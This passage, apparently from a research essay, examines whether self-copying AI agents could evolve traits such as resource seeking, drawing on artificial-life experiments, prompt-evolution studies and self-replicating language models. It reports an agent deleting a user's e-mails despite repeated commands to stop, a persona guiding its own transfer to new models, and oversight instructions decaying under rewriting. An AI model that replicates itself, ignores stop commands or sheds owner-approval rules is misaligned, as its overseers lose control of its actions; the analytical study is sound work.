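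Luck in the environment has the same effect. An agent whose first customer pays promptly may survive with mediocre instructions, and its copies inherit the instructions but not the customer. The setting can also outweigh inherited differences. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the persona did. Within a single story, though, changing the persona could move the success rate from 0% to 100%. The heritability of the same files can therefore fall from high to low as agents' circumstances become less similar.

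Heritability also depends on the trait. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in how strongly models displayed it in conversation, and that the choice of model hardly mattered. An agent can display a persona without anyone's cooperation, but buying computing power depends on customers, prices and providers, so it is probably much less heritable.

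What a copy inherits also depends on when it is made. If a script copies an agent in January and the agent learns in March how to avoid a serious mistake, the copy won't have that lesson. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, showed how much agents can diverge through memory alone. They put 13 agents with identical files on identical simulated islands for 30 hours, with no task. The software wiped each agent's working context every hour, and only its files carried over. Eight agents recorded how to climb to the island's highest point. Another never recorded the jump that climbing requires, never reached a raised platform, and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. Two agents in the Spore.fun trial also diverged through their memories. A script that copied only the starting files would pass on none of these differences.

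Finally, the base model can change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The same model name does not guarantee the same configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can alter the configuration and still regard it as the same model.

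A change that made every agent spend 10 more units would not affect heritability, because the agents' ranking would stay the same. Heritability falls when a change makes some files work better and others worse. The third row of the table suggests this is a real risk, since some prompts suited particular models. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model that its provider promises not to change.

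### The shared base model

Heritability measures how much of the variation among individuals is inherited, so a base model that every agent shares contributes nothing to it, no matter how much of their ability comes from that model. Similarly, people inherit having two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because accidents cause most of the differences.

The base model also limits what the text files can add. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that if a model's weights stay fixed, prompts can only select among the distinctions that the weights already make. Such a model always gives the same next-word probabilities for the same text. If two situations produce exactly the same probabilities whatever text comes before their descriptions, no prompt can make the model treat them differently,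 because a prompt is only more text in front.

For example, suppose a weak base model cannot tell genuine job offers from a certain kind of scam, no matter how it is prompted. Selection among prompts will then never produce an agent that accepts the jobs and refuses the scams. It might still produce agents that refuse both, if the scams cost more than the jobs bring in.

The limit is looser in practice. The proof requires identical outputs under every possible prompt, which nobody can check for a commercial model. It also assumes a fixed description of each situation, but an agent with tools can get a better one. For example, a skill file might include a small program that looks up a sender's address and adds the result to the text, giving the model new information. An agent could also inherit a setting that sends difficult messages to a stronger model. Inherited tools and settings can therefore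 get past the limit, although prompts can't. A provider can also raise the limit for every agent at once by upgrading the model, without any selection.

### Inheriting what a parent learned

An agent writes its lessons into the same folder as its instructions, so a script that copies the folder passes on both. In most animals, what a parent learns does not enter its genes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the agent's form of inheritance Lamarckian and adds that it is undiluted. The copy receives the whole folder, while a parent in a sexual species passes on only half its genes.

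Cloos and colleagues tested whether such memories affect how an agent behaves. They gave each of the 13 agents a series of one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 fresh agents on the same base model. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the fresh ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents.

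The researchers then edited the files. Building more than two towers required extra blocks, which agents could make by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had written down the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them. Erasing this belief made the agent's towers taller. A copy made before the edit would have inherited the mistake too.

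Most of the benefit of an inherited memory often comes from a single entry. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gave fresh agents larger or smaller portions of an earlier agent's memory. Agents whose portion recorded where to find a certain ore almost always succeeded at the tasks that needed it, while those whose portion stopped before that discovery did no better than agents with no memory. The ore's location is useless in another world, so an inherited memory may lose its value when a copy moves somewhere new.

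The benefit of inheriting a parent's work is less certain in broader tests. *AgentGA* (2026) evolved agents that wrote programs for competitions. On average, they outscored 71% of human entrants when they inherited their parents' working folders and 66% when they started from scratch. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from slightly below zero to about 12 percentage points.

Acquired memory strengthens heredity in one way, by creating differences that copies can inherit even among agents that started out identical. If a parent survived because it learned how to pay its server bill, its copy starts with the instructions for doing so. This is probably the most important effect of acquired memory on resource seeking.

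But acquired memory also makes ancestry a weaker guide to an agent's traits. Sibling copies differ once they have different experiences, and an agent that picks up a skill file from an unrelated agent has a trait its ancestors never had. Learning can also raise the average without any selection. If every agent learns to use fewer resources and passes this on, the next generation will do better even if the survivors were chosen at random and S is therefore zero. An observer who saw only the improvement might wrongly attribute it to selection.

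The memory files of Cloos and colleagues' agents also grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything. A base model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-lived lineage will eventually have to summarise what it inherits.

### When text passes through a chain of models

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what such summaries lose. The study used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules that a person who knew them could state in 300 characters. In one condition, one agent played eight lives in a world and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

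All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent with its full history. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from having that history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives.

Liu then separated the causes of the loss, using the ten worlds where each model lost most. Fresh agents that received the complete record of earlier lives did about as well as the agent that had lived them, so changing the agent did not itself cause the loss. In another version, agents still received only a 300-character note, but whoever wrote it could consult the full record. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, and 40% for a weaker one. Most of the strong models' loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries.

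In the two strongest models, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time. If each handover were independent, about half of the correct facts would survive five or six handovers. The next note repeated only 49% to 60% of wrong statements. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. Chains were fairly good at keeping what an earlier agent had worked out, but poor at working out anything that took more than one life to see.

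Other chain experiments measured properties of a text, such as its toxicity and length, instead of its facts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models repeatedly received a text and passed on their own version. The texts drifted towards typical values, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) explains that the earlier study estimated this pull by comparing each text's starting value with its final one. This is the same calculation as the slope between parents and copies, but over many generations. If all the texts end up equally toxic whatever their starting toxicity, the slope is zero and the chain has passed on none of the original differences.

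That kind of convergence can make separate lineages more similar. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), a measure of the difference between five chains fell by more than half over ten generations, though filtering the output for quality slowed the convergence. The wording can still keep changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote 450 paragraphs 50 times each. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred, and the chains produced roughly 20 to 27 distinct sentences for every original sentence.

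An agent avoids all of these losses if it copies its folder, but not if it briefs its successor in its own words. Some agents do begin with such a briefing. Bau Lab's agent Flux took shape in a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of being set up by a person. In a lineage that reproduces this way, selection would have to spread a useful habit faster than retelling degrades it.

### Rebuilding a persona on another model

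If its provider closes its account, an agent would need to run on a different base model, where the same files may produce different behaviour. In April 2026, researchers reported testing whether a persona could direct its own move to another model. They used an "awakened" persona from Reddit, defined by a long prompt about recursion and becoming.

First they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on selected examples, until it favoured the persona even without the prompt. This model was the parent. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

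1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a helper, explained fine-tuning to the parent and asked what a successor should preserve.
2. The helper turned the answers into a specification, which listed topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid.
3. The helper and the parent produced 50 conversations that followed the specification.
4. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on those conversations, and later did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company.

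The researchers judged fidelity in two ways. In the first test, a model without the persona prompt rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2, and its score was the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the parent +0.88 and the offspring +1.38. Llama's score barely changed, from +0.25 to +0.42.

In the second test, the parent saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick out its own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the persona prompt, the parent picked correctly 58% of the time against its GPT-4o offspring and 52% against the Llama version, so it could not reliably tell either from itself. When the GPT-4o offspring ran without the prompt, the parent was right 98% of the time, which suggests that most of the recognisable persona was still in the prompt text.

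The judge was not very reliable. Against ordinary GPT-4o with the persona prompt, it chose correctly only 22% of the time, so it could tell the two apart but usually mistook the other model's answers for its own. An earlier version of its instructions had led it to pick the Llama version over itself 74% of the time, and the researchers then added a warning against caricatures. Fifty questions are also too few to establish a close match, since a score of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%.

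The persona also had help copying itself. It chose what to preserve, while people and a more capable model supplied the procedure, the training and the money. Because the researchers copied only one persona, the experiment cannot measure heritability, which is the extent to which differences between parents carry over to their copies. A test of heritability would start with several variants, some thriftier or keener on paid work than others, and check whether each copy resembled its own parent more than the other variants.

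## Where do mutations come from, and how many can a lineage bear?

Copying a text file almost never introduces an error. Ray had to program Tierra to flip bits to get any variation, and agents that copied their folders exactly and changed nothing else would have only the differences they started with. But agents' files change all the time for other reasons. If an agent writes down a lesson and a script later copies its folder, the copy inherits that lesson as a mutation.

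Random mutations push a trait up about as often as down. Mutation bias is a tendency of copying or rewriting to push a trait one way even without selection. Guided variation consists of an intelligent process's attempts at improvement. Most sources of change in agent files mix these.

| Source of change | Example | Usual character |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent appends | "This customer pays late" | Guided when the agent draws a lesson, but partly random because events decide what it records |
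| Summaries | A month of logs becomes ten lines | Biased towards short, general text |
| Rewriting by a language model | A script rewords a sentence | Biased towards the model's habits, and guided if it has instructions to improve the text |
| Text from users or other agents | Advice in an e-mail ends up in memory | Guided by the sender's aims, if by anything |
| Borrowed skills | The agent installs a shared invoicing skill | Guided by the skill's author |
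| Human edits | The owner deletes a rude line | Guided by what the owner wants |

The same change can be guided for one trait and random for another. When an owner edits a file to make an agent more polite, the edit may accidentally help or hurt the agent's ability to survive on its own.

### How the files change

The simplest mutation is an addition to an agent's files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the risk that agents like OpenClaw will spread by copying their own files, counts even one added line as a mutation. The files that make one such agent distinctive total only about 50 kilobytes, so a few new lines can matter.

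Summaries mostly remove information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a "brevity bias", in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt shrink it to short, generic advice. It also describes "context collapse", in which a model asked to rewrite all its accumulated notes replaces them with a much less informative summary, and its performance drops sharply.

An OpenClaw agent lost an instruction from Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, in this way. Yue explained in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that she had told the agent to suggest which e-mails to delete but to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working text, and the summary left out the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete e-mails despite repeated commands to stop. This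 happened within a single session, but an agent that saved such a summary to its memory file would pass the omission on to its copies.

Language models can also be biased towards making text longer. In *MadEvolve* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote programs for analysing cosmological data and kept adding adjustable parameters until the researchers set a limit. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each kind of file.

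Skills and other text that reach an agent from outside its lineage can be harmful. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites ClawHavoc as a major real case of the danger from shared skills, and the Spore.fun trial showed that outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory.

The copying procedure can itself be faulty. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, searched a billion random Avida programs and found 75 that could reproduce. Of these, 53 miscopied themselves in the same way every time, even with random mutation switched off. Their offspring were still viable and eventually gave rise to accurate copiers. Similarly, if an agent's copying instructions listed the persona and memory files but omitted the skills folder, every copy would lack its parent's skills.

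### Adding mutation bias to selection

Unlike the breeder's equation, the Price equation allows for copying that itself pushes a trait up or down. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it to introduce a model of AI systems that design their own successors. In words, it is:

change in the average = effect of selection + average change between parents and copies

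An agent's fitness is the average number of viable copies it leaves, and its relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. The effect of selection is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The second term weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

In the earlier example, agents bought an average of 20 units of computing power a week, and those that left copies bought an average of 24, so the effect of selection was +4. With a heritability of 0.2, the copies averaged 20.8. That is 3.2 less than their parents' average, so the population's average rose by 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 units.

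If the model rewording the files also tends to cut the line about topping up the account, taking another unit off every copy, the second term becomes −4.2 and the average falls to 19.8, even though selection still favours heavy buyers. If the model tended to add such a line instead, and this added one unit to every copy, the average would rise by 1.8 units. More than half of that gain would have occurred without selection, so an experiment needs a control population that copies agents at random.

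### Why prose survives changes that would break a program

A base model responds to the meaning of a sentence, so "send the invoice before starting the work" and "always bill first" lead to much the same behaviour. A spelling mistake usually makes no difference either, whereas one missing bracket can stop a program from running.

*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) measured the difference using financial trading rules. In one version of the system, a language model edited an English description of a rule and then translated it into code. In another, a hand-designed routine edited the code directly. The researchers ran each parent and child on the same market data and compared their trading signals. They called a mutation catastrophic if the child still ran but its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return adjusted for risk, fell by more than one. This happened with 9% of the edits to descriptions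 and 14% of the edits to code.

Edits to descriptions also had more predictable effects than direct edits to code. When an edit to a description changed the code only slightly, trading behaviour usually changed only slightly too. The rank correlation between the size of the code change and the size of the behaviour change was 0.88 for edits to descriptions and 0.44 for direct edits to code.

Part of this gap may come from the different editors. When Siper and colleagues had a similarly trained language model edit the code, edits to descriptions still generally preserved more of the parent's performance for a given change in behaviour. But editing descriptions had only a modest advantage in the search as a whole.

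Prose may also be robust because its parts are less connected. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* found that simulated organisms tolerate mutations better when their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. An agent that loses its line about tone can still send invoices. But one wrong character in a password or wallet address in its folder can cut the agent off from its money.

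The same tolerance gives selection less variation to act on. A rewording that leaves behaviour unchanged spreads or disappears by chance, which is called drift. After a hundred generations, a lineage's files could look completely different and still produce the same agent. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* shows that very different texts can do the same job. Language models rewrote programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, and over many rounds, separate runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike, although their source code did not converge.

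Asking a model for bigger changes may not produce bigger changes in behaviour. Before Siper and colleagues trained their model on the measured effects of edits, the correlation between the requested level of change ("low", "medium" or "high") and the actual change in behaviour was 0.02. Training raised it to 0.82. The maintenance script in the invoice example might therefore have little control over its mutation rate, even if it asked for light rewording.

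### The error threshold

Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that a population with a long genome can lose its best variant through copying errors alone, even while selection favours that variant. His theory describes a quasispecies, which is a cloud of related mutants that selection and mutation hold in balance. A favoured variant persists in the cloud only if its copying fidelity times its reproductive advantage exceeds 1. In the form given by *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026), the condition is equivalent to:

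Qᴸ × s > 1

For agents, Q is the chance of copying one essential instruction correctly and L is the number of essential instructions, so Qᴸ is the share of copies in which all of them are intact. The advantage, s, is the number of copies the favoured variant leaves, divided by the population's average.

If a variant has 100 essential instructions and each has a 1% chance of being miscopied, about 37% of its copies are intact (0.99¹⁰⁰). The variant must then leave at least 2.7 times as many copies as average (1 ÷ 0.37). If the error rate is 0.1%, about 90% of copies are intact, and the variant needs to leave only about 1.1 times as many copies as average.

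| Error rate per instruction | Advantage needed with 10 essential instructions | Advantage needed with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 1% | 1.1-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 12% | 3.6-fold | About 360,000-fold |

The last row uses roughly the rate at which the two strongest models in Liu's experiment lost a correct fact when one agent briefed the next. At that rate, a lineage with a twofold advantage could maintain only about five essential facts. A lineage that copies its folder exactly has an error rate close to zero and is far from the threshold.

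These figures are rough. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns that the formula applies only to a fitness landscape with a single peak, where one exact sequence does well and every other sequence does equally badly. Agents are unlikely to face such a landscape, because a copy that has lost one instruction will often work almost as well as its parent.

Lost instructions can also come back. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows that there is no strict threshold if mutations sometimes restore the favoured variant, although very rare restoration changes little in practice. Restoration may be fairly common among agents. In Liu's chains, a fact missing from one note reappeared in the next about 15% of the time. A base model could easily reinvent the rule about billing first, because it is ordinary business advice, but not a particular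 customer's address.

Weak agents probably need longer instructions than capable ones, so they must also copy them more accurately.

A population can survive crossing the error threshold. Bull and colleagues multiply the number of offspring a variant leaves by the fraction without mutations, and call the result its replacement rate. A variant disappears from the population when a rival has a higher replacement rate. The population dies out when even the best variant's rate is below 1. For example, an agent that leaves 1.1 copies on average, 80% of them without mutations, has a replacement rate of 0.88.

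### When the slower program wins

Suppose one agent follows detailed instructions and leaves three copies on average, but rewording damages the instructions so often that only 40% of the copies work as well as their parent. Another follows simpler instructions and leaves two copies on average, of which 90% work as well as their parent. Their replacement rates, meaning the average number of copies that work as well as the parent, are 1.2 and 1.8, so the second agent's descendants take over even though it leaves fewer copies.

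Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this effect in Avida in 2001. They started a pair of populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the other's mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had these 12 pairs of programs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

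Caltech, where Wilke worked at the time, described the faster programs as being on a "high and narrow peak" of the fitness landscape, where even small mutations sharply lower fitness. The slower programs were on a lower but flatter peak, so mutations did them less harm. The researchers called the result "survival of the flattest". *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* attributes the slower programs' robustness to their earlier adaptation to a high mutation rate.

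If the same holds for agents, frequent rewriting should favour instructions that keep their meaning when paraphrased over those that earn the most. A simple habit like billing first could outlast a profitable but complicated pricing scheme.

### Selection can turn mutation down too far

Mutation rates can evolve too. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that averaged about 4.6 mutations per program per generation ended fittest. The researchers then let each program inherit its own mutation rate, which could change from one generation to the next. Whether these populations started above or below the best fixed rate, their mutation rates ended at less than a hundredth of it. They were also far less fit than the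 populations held at the best rate.

Clune and colleagues had programs fixed at the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that affect a program harm it immediately, whereas a rare improvement may not come for hundreds of generations.

The evolved mutation rates also depended on the shape of the fitness landscape. In a simplified world, they came close to the best value when every step on the way to higher fitness was itself an improvement, or when the population had to cross only a narrow valley of low fitness. When the valley was wide, the rates again fell far too low.

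Agents could also inherit a mutation rate, for instance through an instruction to copy the folder exactly or to revise it first. If revisions usually do harm, lineages that copy exactly will tend to win, and some populations of self-copying language models have switched mutation off. An agent lineage that did this could keep an early success like billing first, but stop producing the variants it would need to cross a wide fitness valley, such as the costly steps towards a second server.

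### When a language model does the rewriting

If revisions usually help, a lineage that revises its files would gain immediately as well as in the long run, and selection would act less strongly against revision. Language models can make revisions that usually help because they encode a good deal about what makes instructions work. The variation is then guided, although selection may still be blind in the sense that nobody chooses the survivors for their resource seeking.

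Researchers have studied guided variation mainly in systems that evolve prompts to raise a score. EvoPrompt was an early example, and *Promptbreeder* took the idea further. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved instructions for answering questions in a given subject. Each member of the population had task prompts and a "mutation prompt", which was an instruction for rewriting them. The system worked as follows:

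1. It picked two members at random and scored each on 100 questions.
2. It gave the better member's task prompt and mutation prompt to a language model, which wrote a new version.
3. It replaced the worse member with the new version.

The mutation prompts also changed over time, so the population could evolve better ways of rewriting. On a set of school maths problems, Promptbreeder scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO, another method that uses a language model to improve prompts. OPRO's best prompt was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, while Promptbreeder's was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Few people would have predicted that Promptbreeder's prompt would score higher, so selection can matter even when an intelligent process proposes the variants.

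GEPA, a later system, makes much more informed changes. A language model reads a record of what the system did, including its reasoning and any error messages, then identifies the instruction at fault and rewrites it (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025). GEPA keeps the new prompt for further testing only if it beats the old one on a small batch of examples. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It can also merge two prompts that share an ancestor, but according to *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), the original work left open when this is worthwhile.

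Guided mutation also outperformed random mutation when researchers changed only the source of mutations. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) used a language model to evolve mathematical formulas that fit data. The formulas were less accurate when a standard routine that swaps random pieces of a formula replaced the model, although the comparison covered only two datasets and five runs. In *MadEvolve*, between 13% and 30% of mutations improved on their parent, depending on the problem, and the four runs used 2,126 mutations in total. Each population in Lenski and colleagues' main Avida experiment went through 12.2 million variants on average. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but guided variation could plausibly greatly reduce the number of generations an agent lineage needs.

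In Harris's model, each system designs its successors, and nothing prevents them from being worse, so average fitness can fall to zero. Fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it. An agent that sometimes copies its folder exactly comes close to meeting the locked-copy condition, but one that always redesigns its successor may not.

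### Can weak agents guide their own variation?

Small models have often been poor at improving their own instructions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found OPRO ineffective with them. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reported similar trouble, and OPRO did much better on two financial question-answering tasks when the researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) found the same pattern when models edited their own weights. In one model family, only the largest model improved, and the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves.

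Diagnosing failures seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) found that language models struggled to understand why another model had failed, and that even a valid diagnosis did not always lead to a suitable prompt. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) found that smaller models could write effective prompts when given detailed patterns to follow.

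Other systems appear to strengthen the case for weak models. In *MadEvolve*, 26.3% of mutations by lightweight models improved on the parent, compared with 27.9% for frontier models. But the lightweight group included Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest success rate of all, so these models were weak only by comparison with larger ones. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sent about 90% of rewriting requests to a small model and used a larger one for occasional changes of approach. It got the best score on six of seven programming problems, for about a seventh to a third of the usual cost.

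LEVI could rely on a small model because the software around it kept a varied archive of successful programs, discarded near-duplicates and scored every candidate. A population of self-funding agents would have no such archive, and nobody would test new versions before they started running. About three quarters of the mutations in *MadEvolve* failed to improve on the parent. A search program can discard these, but an agent lineage has to pay for a server to identify them.

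Guided variation therefore makes it harder to test whether weak agents suffice. If a strong model rewrites the files of weak agents and they become good at staying funded, the strong model may have supplied the foresight they lacked. In a fair test, the rewriting model would keep the text readable but have no information about which agents survived, how they earn money or what would count as an improvement. If resource seeking spread under those conditions, but not when agents were copied at random, blind selection would be the best explanation.

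## Can model weights themselves evolve?

Agents that rent a base model can pass on only their files. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own server can also pass on the model's weights by copying the whole weight file. This takes few resources and is exact, but because every copy is identical, selection has no variation in the weights to act on. If several different models copied themselves this way, selection could make one of them more common, but it could not produce a new model.

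In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze tested three ways around this problem and proposed a fourth.

| What the parent passes on | Where changes come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its weight file, copied exactly | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains the child | Slips in writing out the program | Evolves, in very small models |
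| Its weights, through a program that alters them | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves slightly and stalls |
| A training program and samples of its own writing | Slips in writing out the program | The child copies the program well and the knowledge poorly |
| Its weights and a text for further training | Changes to the text | Untested |

### A program that trains its own successor

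In the first method, a model passes on a text instead of its weights. The text is a program for training a new model, and the new model learns to write out the same text. This follows John von Neumann's scheme for self-reproducing machines, in which a machine uses one description of itself twice, first as building instructions and then as something to copy into the offspring. Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the cycle:

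1. It gives the parent the phrase "Let there be life!", and the parent writes out a program.
2. It runs the program in an empty folder, and the program writes a training script.
3. It runs the script, which builds a new network with random weights and trains it to recite the program in response to the phrase.
4. It gives the phrase to the new model, and the cycle starts again.

The parent picks each character partly at random, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. If the program still works with the error, the child learns that version and passes it on. These errors are the mutations, so the experimenter doesn't have to add them the way Ray did in Tierra.

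The first ancestor's program was 1,791 characters long and trained a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring programs in each. In each generation, 14 to 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. One offspring misspelled the name of the file in which it had to save its model, so the box could not find the model. To see whether harmless errors were inherited, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which Python ignores. A misspelling soon appeared in a comment, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

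Program code evolves poorly if nearly every change breaks it. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) dealt with this by having their networks copy an inherited string of 100 bits, which a separate network turned into a program. The researchers had trained this separate network to tolerate small errors. A population of 1,000 adapted over 6,000 generations, and its mutation rate also evolved.

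Hintze instead added 48 "genes" to the program. Each is a comment line containing a simple arithmetic step, such as "subtract 10", and together these steps determine settings such as the network's size and how fast it learns. The training script skips any line it cannot read, so a mutation in a gene raises or lowers a setting without breaking the program.

### From 5.5% to 92% exact copies

For the main population experiment, Hintze chose settings that made the ancestor a bad copier, with only about 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies. The population had 100 places, and each model received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion of these for its own training. Each offspring required another trillion, so the ancestor had enough left to produce 24. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 at random, without scoring them.

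The population nearly died out at first, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, 92% of a typical working model's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations were responsible, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. Each had deleted the line break between two genes, which made both unreadable:

| Model | Change in its settings | Exact copies among its offspring |
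|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 2 of 24 |
| First mutant, generation 2 | Slightly larger network, longer training allowed | 12 of 21 |
| Second mutant, generation 3 | Learns 2.5 times as fast, trains to a stricter standard | 21 of 25 |

Nobody chose these mutations, and the models could not plan, so this is blind selection. But this was only one population, and the trait that improved was self-copying. As in Tierra, two small steps were enough because each gave an immediate advantage.

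In an earlier run, the box had chosen parents in proportion to how little computation they used for training. A mutant appeared whose genes no longer worked, so it barely trained its network. Because it used so little computation, it took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. A maintenance script that refilled empty servers with whichever agent had the smallest bill could likewise select an agent that costs little because it no longer works.

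### What selection keeps and what it lets decay

Hintze then followed three lineages for longer. At each step, the software tested several children, kept one of the fittest that could reproduce, and discarded the parent.

The first lineage's fitness depended on copying reliably and with little compute. The number of operations per copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a reduction of more than 20,000-fold. Selection for copying with less compute also removed the attention layer, which relates each part of a text to earlier parts and which most language models depend on. A model can recite one fixed text without attention by storing which character belongs at each position.

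This lineage's program also contained a short story by Ambrose Bierce as a comment. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and about 40% of its length. The second lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and its models could answer questions about them, but answering correctly did not affect fitness. After 300 steps, mutations had damaged 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100.

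The third lineage had a task, a simple game in which a paddle must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The paddle has a blind spot, so a single view doesn't always show a block's size, and playing well requires memory of earlier views. The lineage's program included a controller for the game, a table of 64 letters with one letter for each combination of current view and memory. Each letter stands for a move and a new memory. The controller began with random letters and handled 47.5% of the trials correctly. By step 8 it had passed 77.5%, the best possible score without memory, and at step 107 it handled every trial correctly. This took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

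The controller improved quickly because the ancestor contained a "self-mutator". Its training script showed the new model several versions of the controller with some letters changed at random, so the model learned to reproduce most of the program exactly but vary the controller by about four letters per copy. But parts of the program that selection did not act on got worse. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make each copy. At step 97, the self-mutator damaged itself and could no longer produce three of the twelve letters.

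This third experiment is closer to breeding, since the software scored the controllers and picked the best. An ordinary program that mutated the table without a language model improved about as fast. The result is evidence that a self-copying model can carry a trait while selection improves it, but not that language models are especially good at evolving. Hintze nevertheless warns that someone could now evolve a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

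An agent lineage could lose material that selection doesn't preserve in the same way if a model kept rewriting its files. Instructions that bring in money would survive, but a line telling the agent to ask its owner before spending might decay because it doesn't affect how many copies the agent leaves.

### When the weights are the inherited material

Training every child from scratch takes a lot of compute. In the second method, the model still writes out a program, but the program loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the child. An error in writing out the program can affect that child, but only changes to the weights are inherited.

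The ancestor had 10,761 weights, and its program again contained a block-game controller that handled half the trials correctly. Each additional correct trial multiplied a model's expected number of children by 1.2. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average number of weights changed per copy | Models still working at the end | Average accuracy | Best population |
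|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | Most populations had died out | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At every rate, accuracy rose a little and then stalled, and no population came close to a perfect controller. Meanwhile, the share of models that still worked fell from about 90%. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by generation 1,327, and at the next-highest rate, 12 died out.

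Biologists call this kind of extinction mutational meltdown. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three phases. In the first, harmful mutations build up while the population grows. In the second, the individuals with the fewest mutations occasionally leave no offspring by chance. Without sex or some other way of mixing genes, their genome can't be rebuilt, so the best remaining one is slightly worse. This repeats until the average individual leaves fewer than one offspring, and in the third phase the population collapses.

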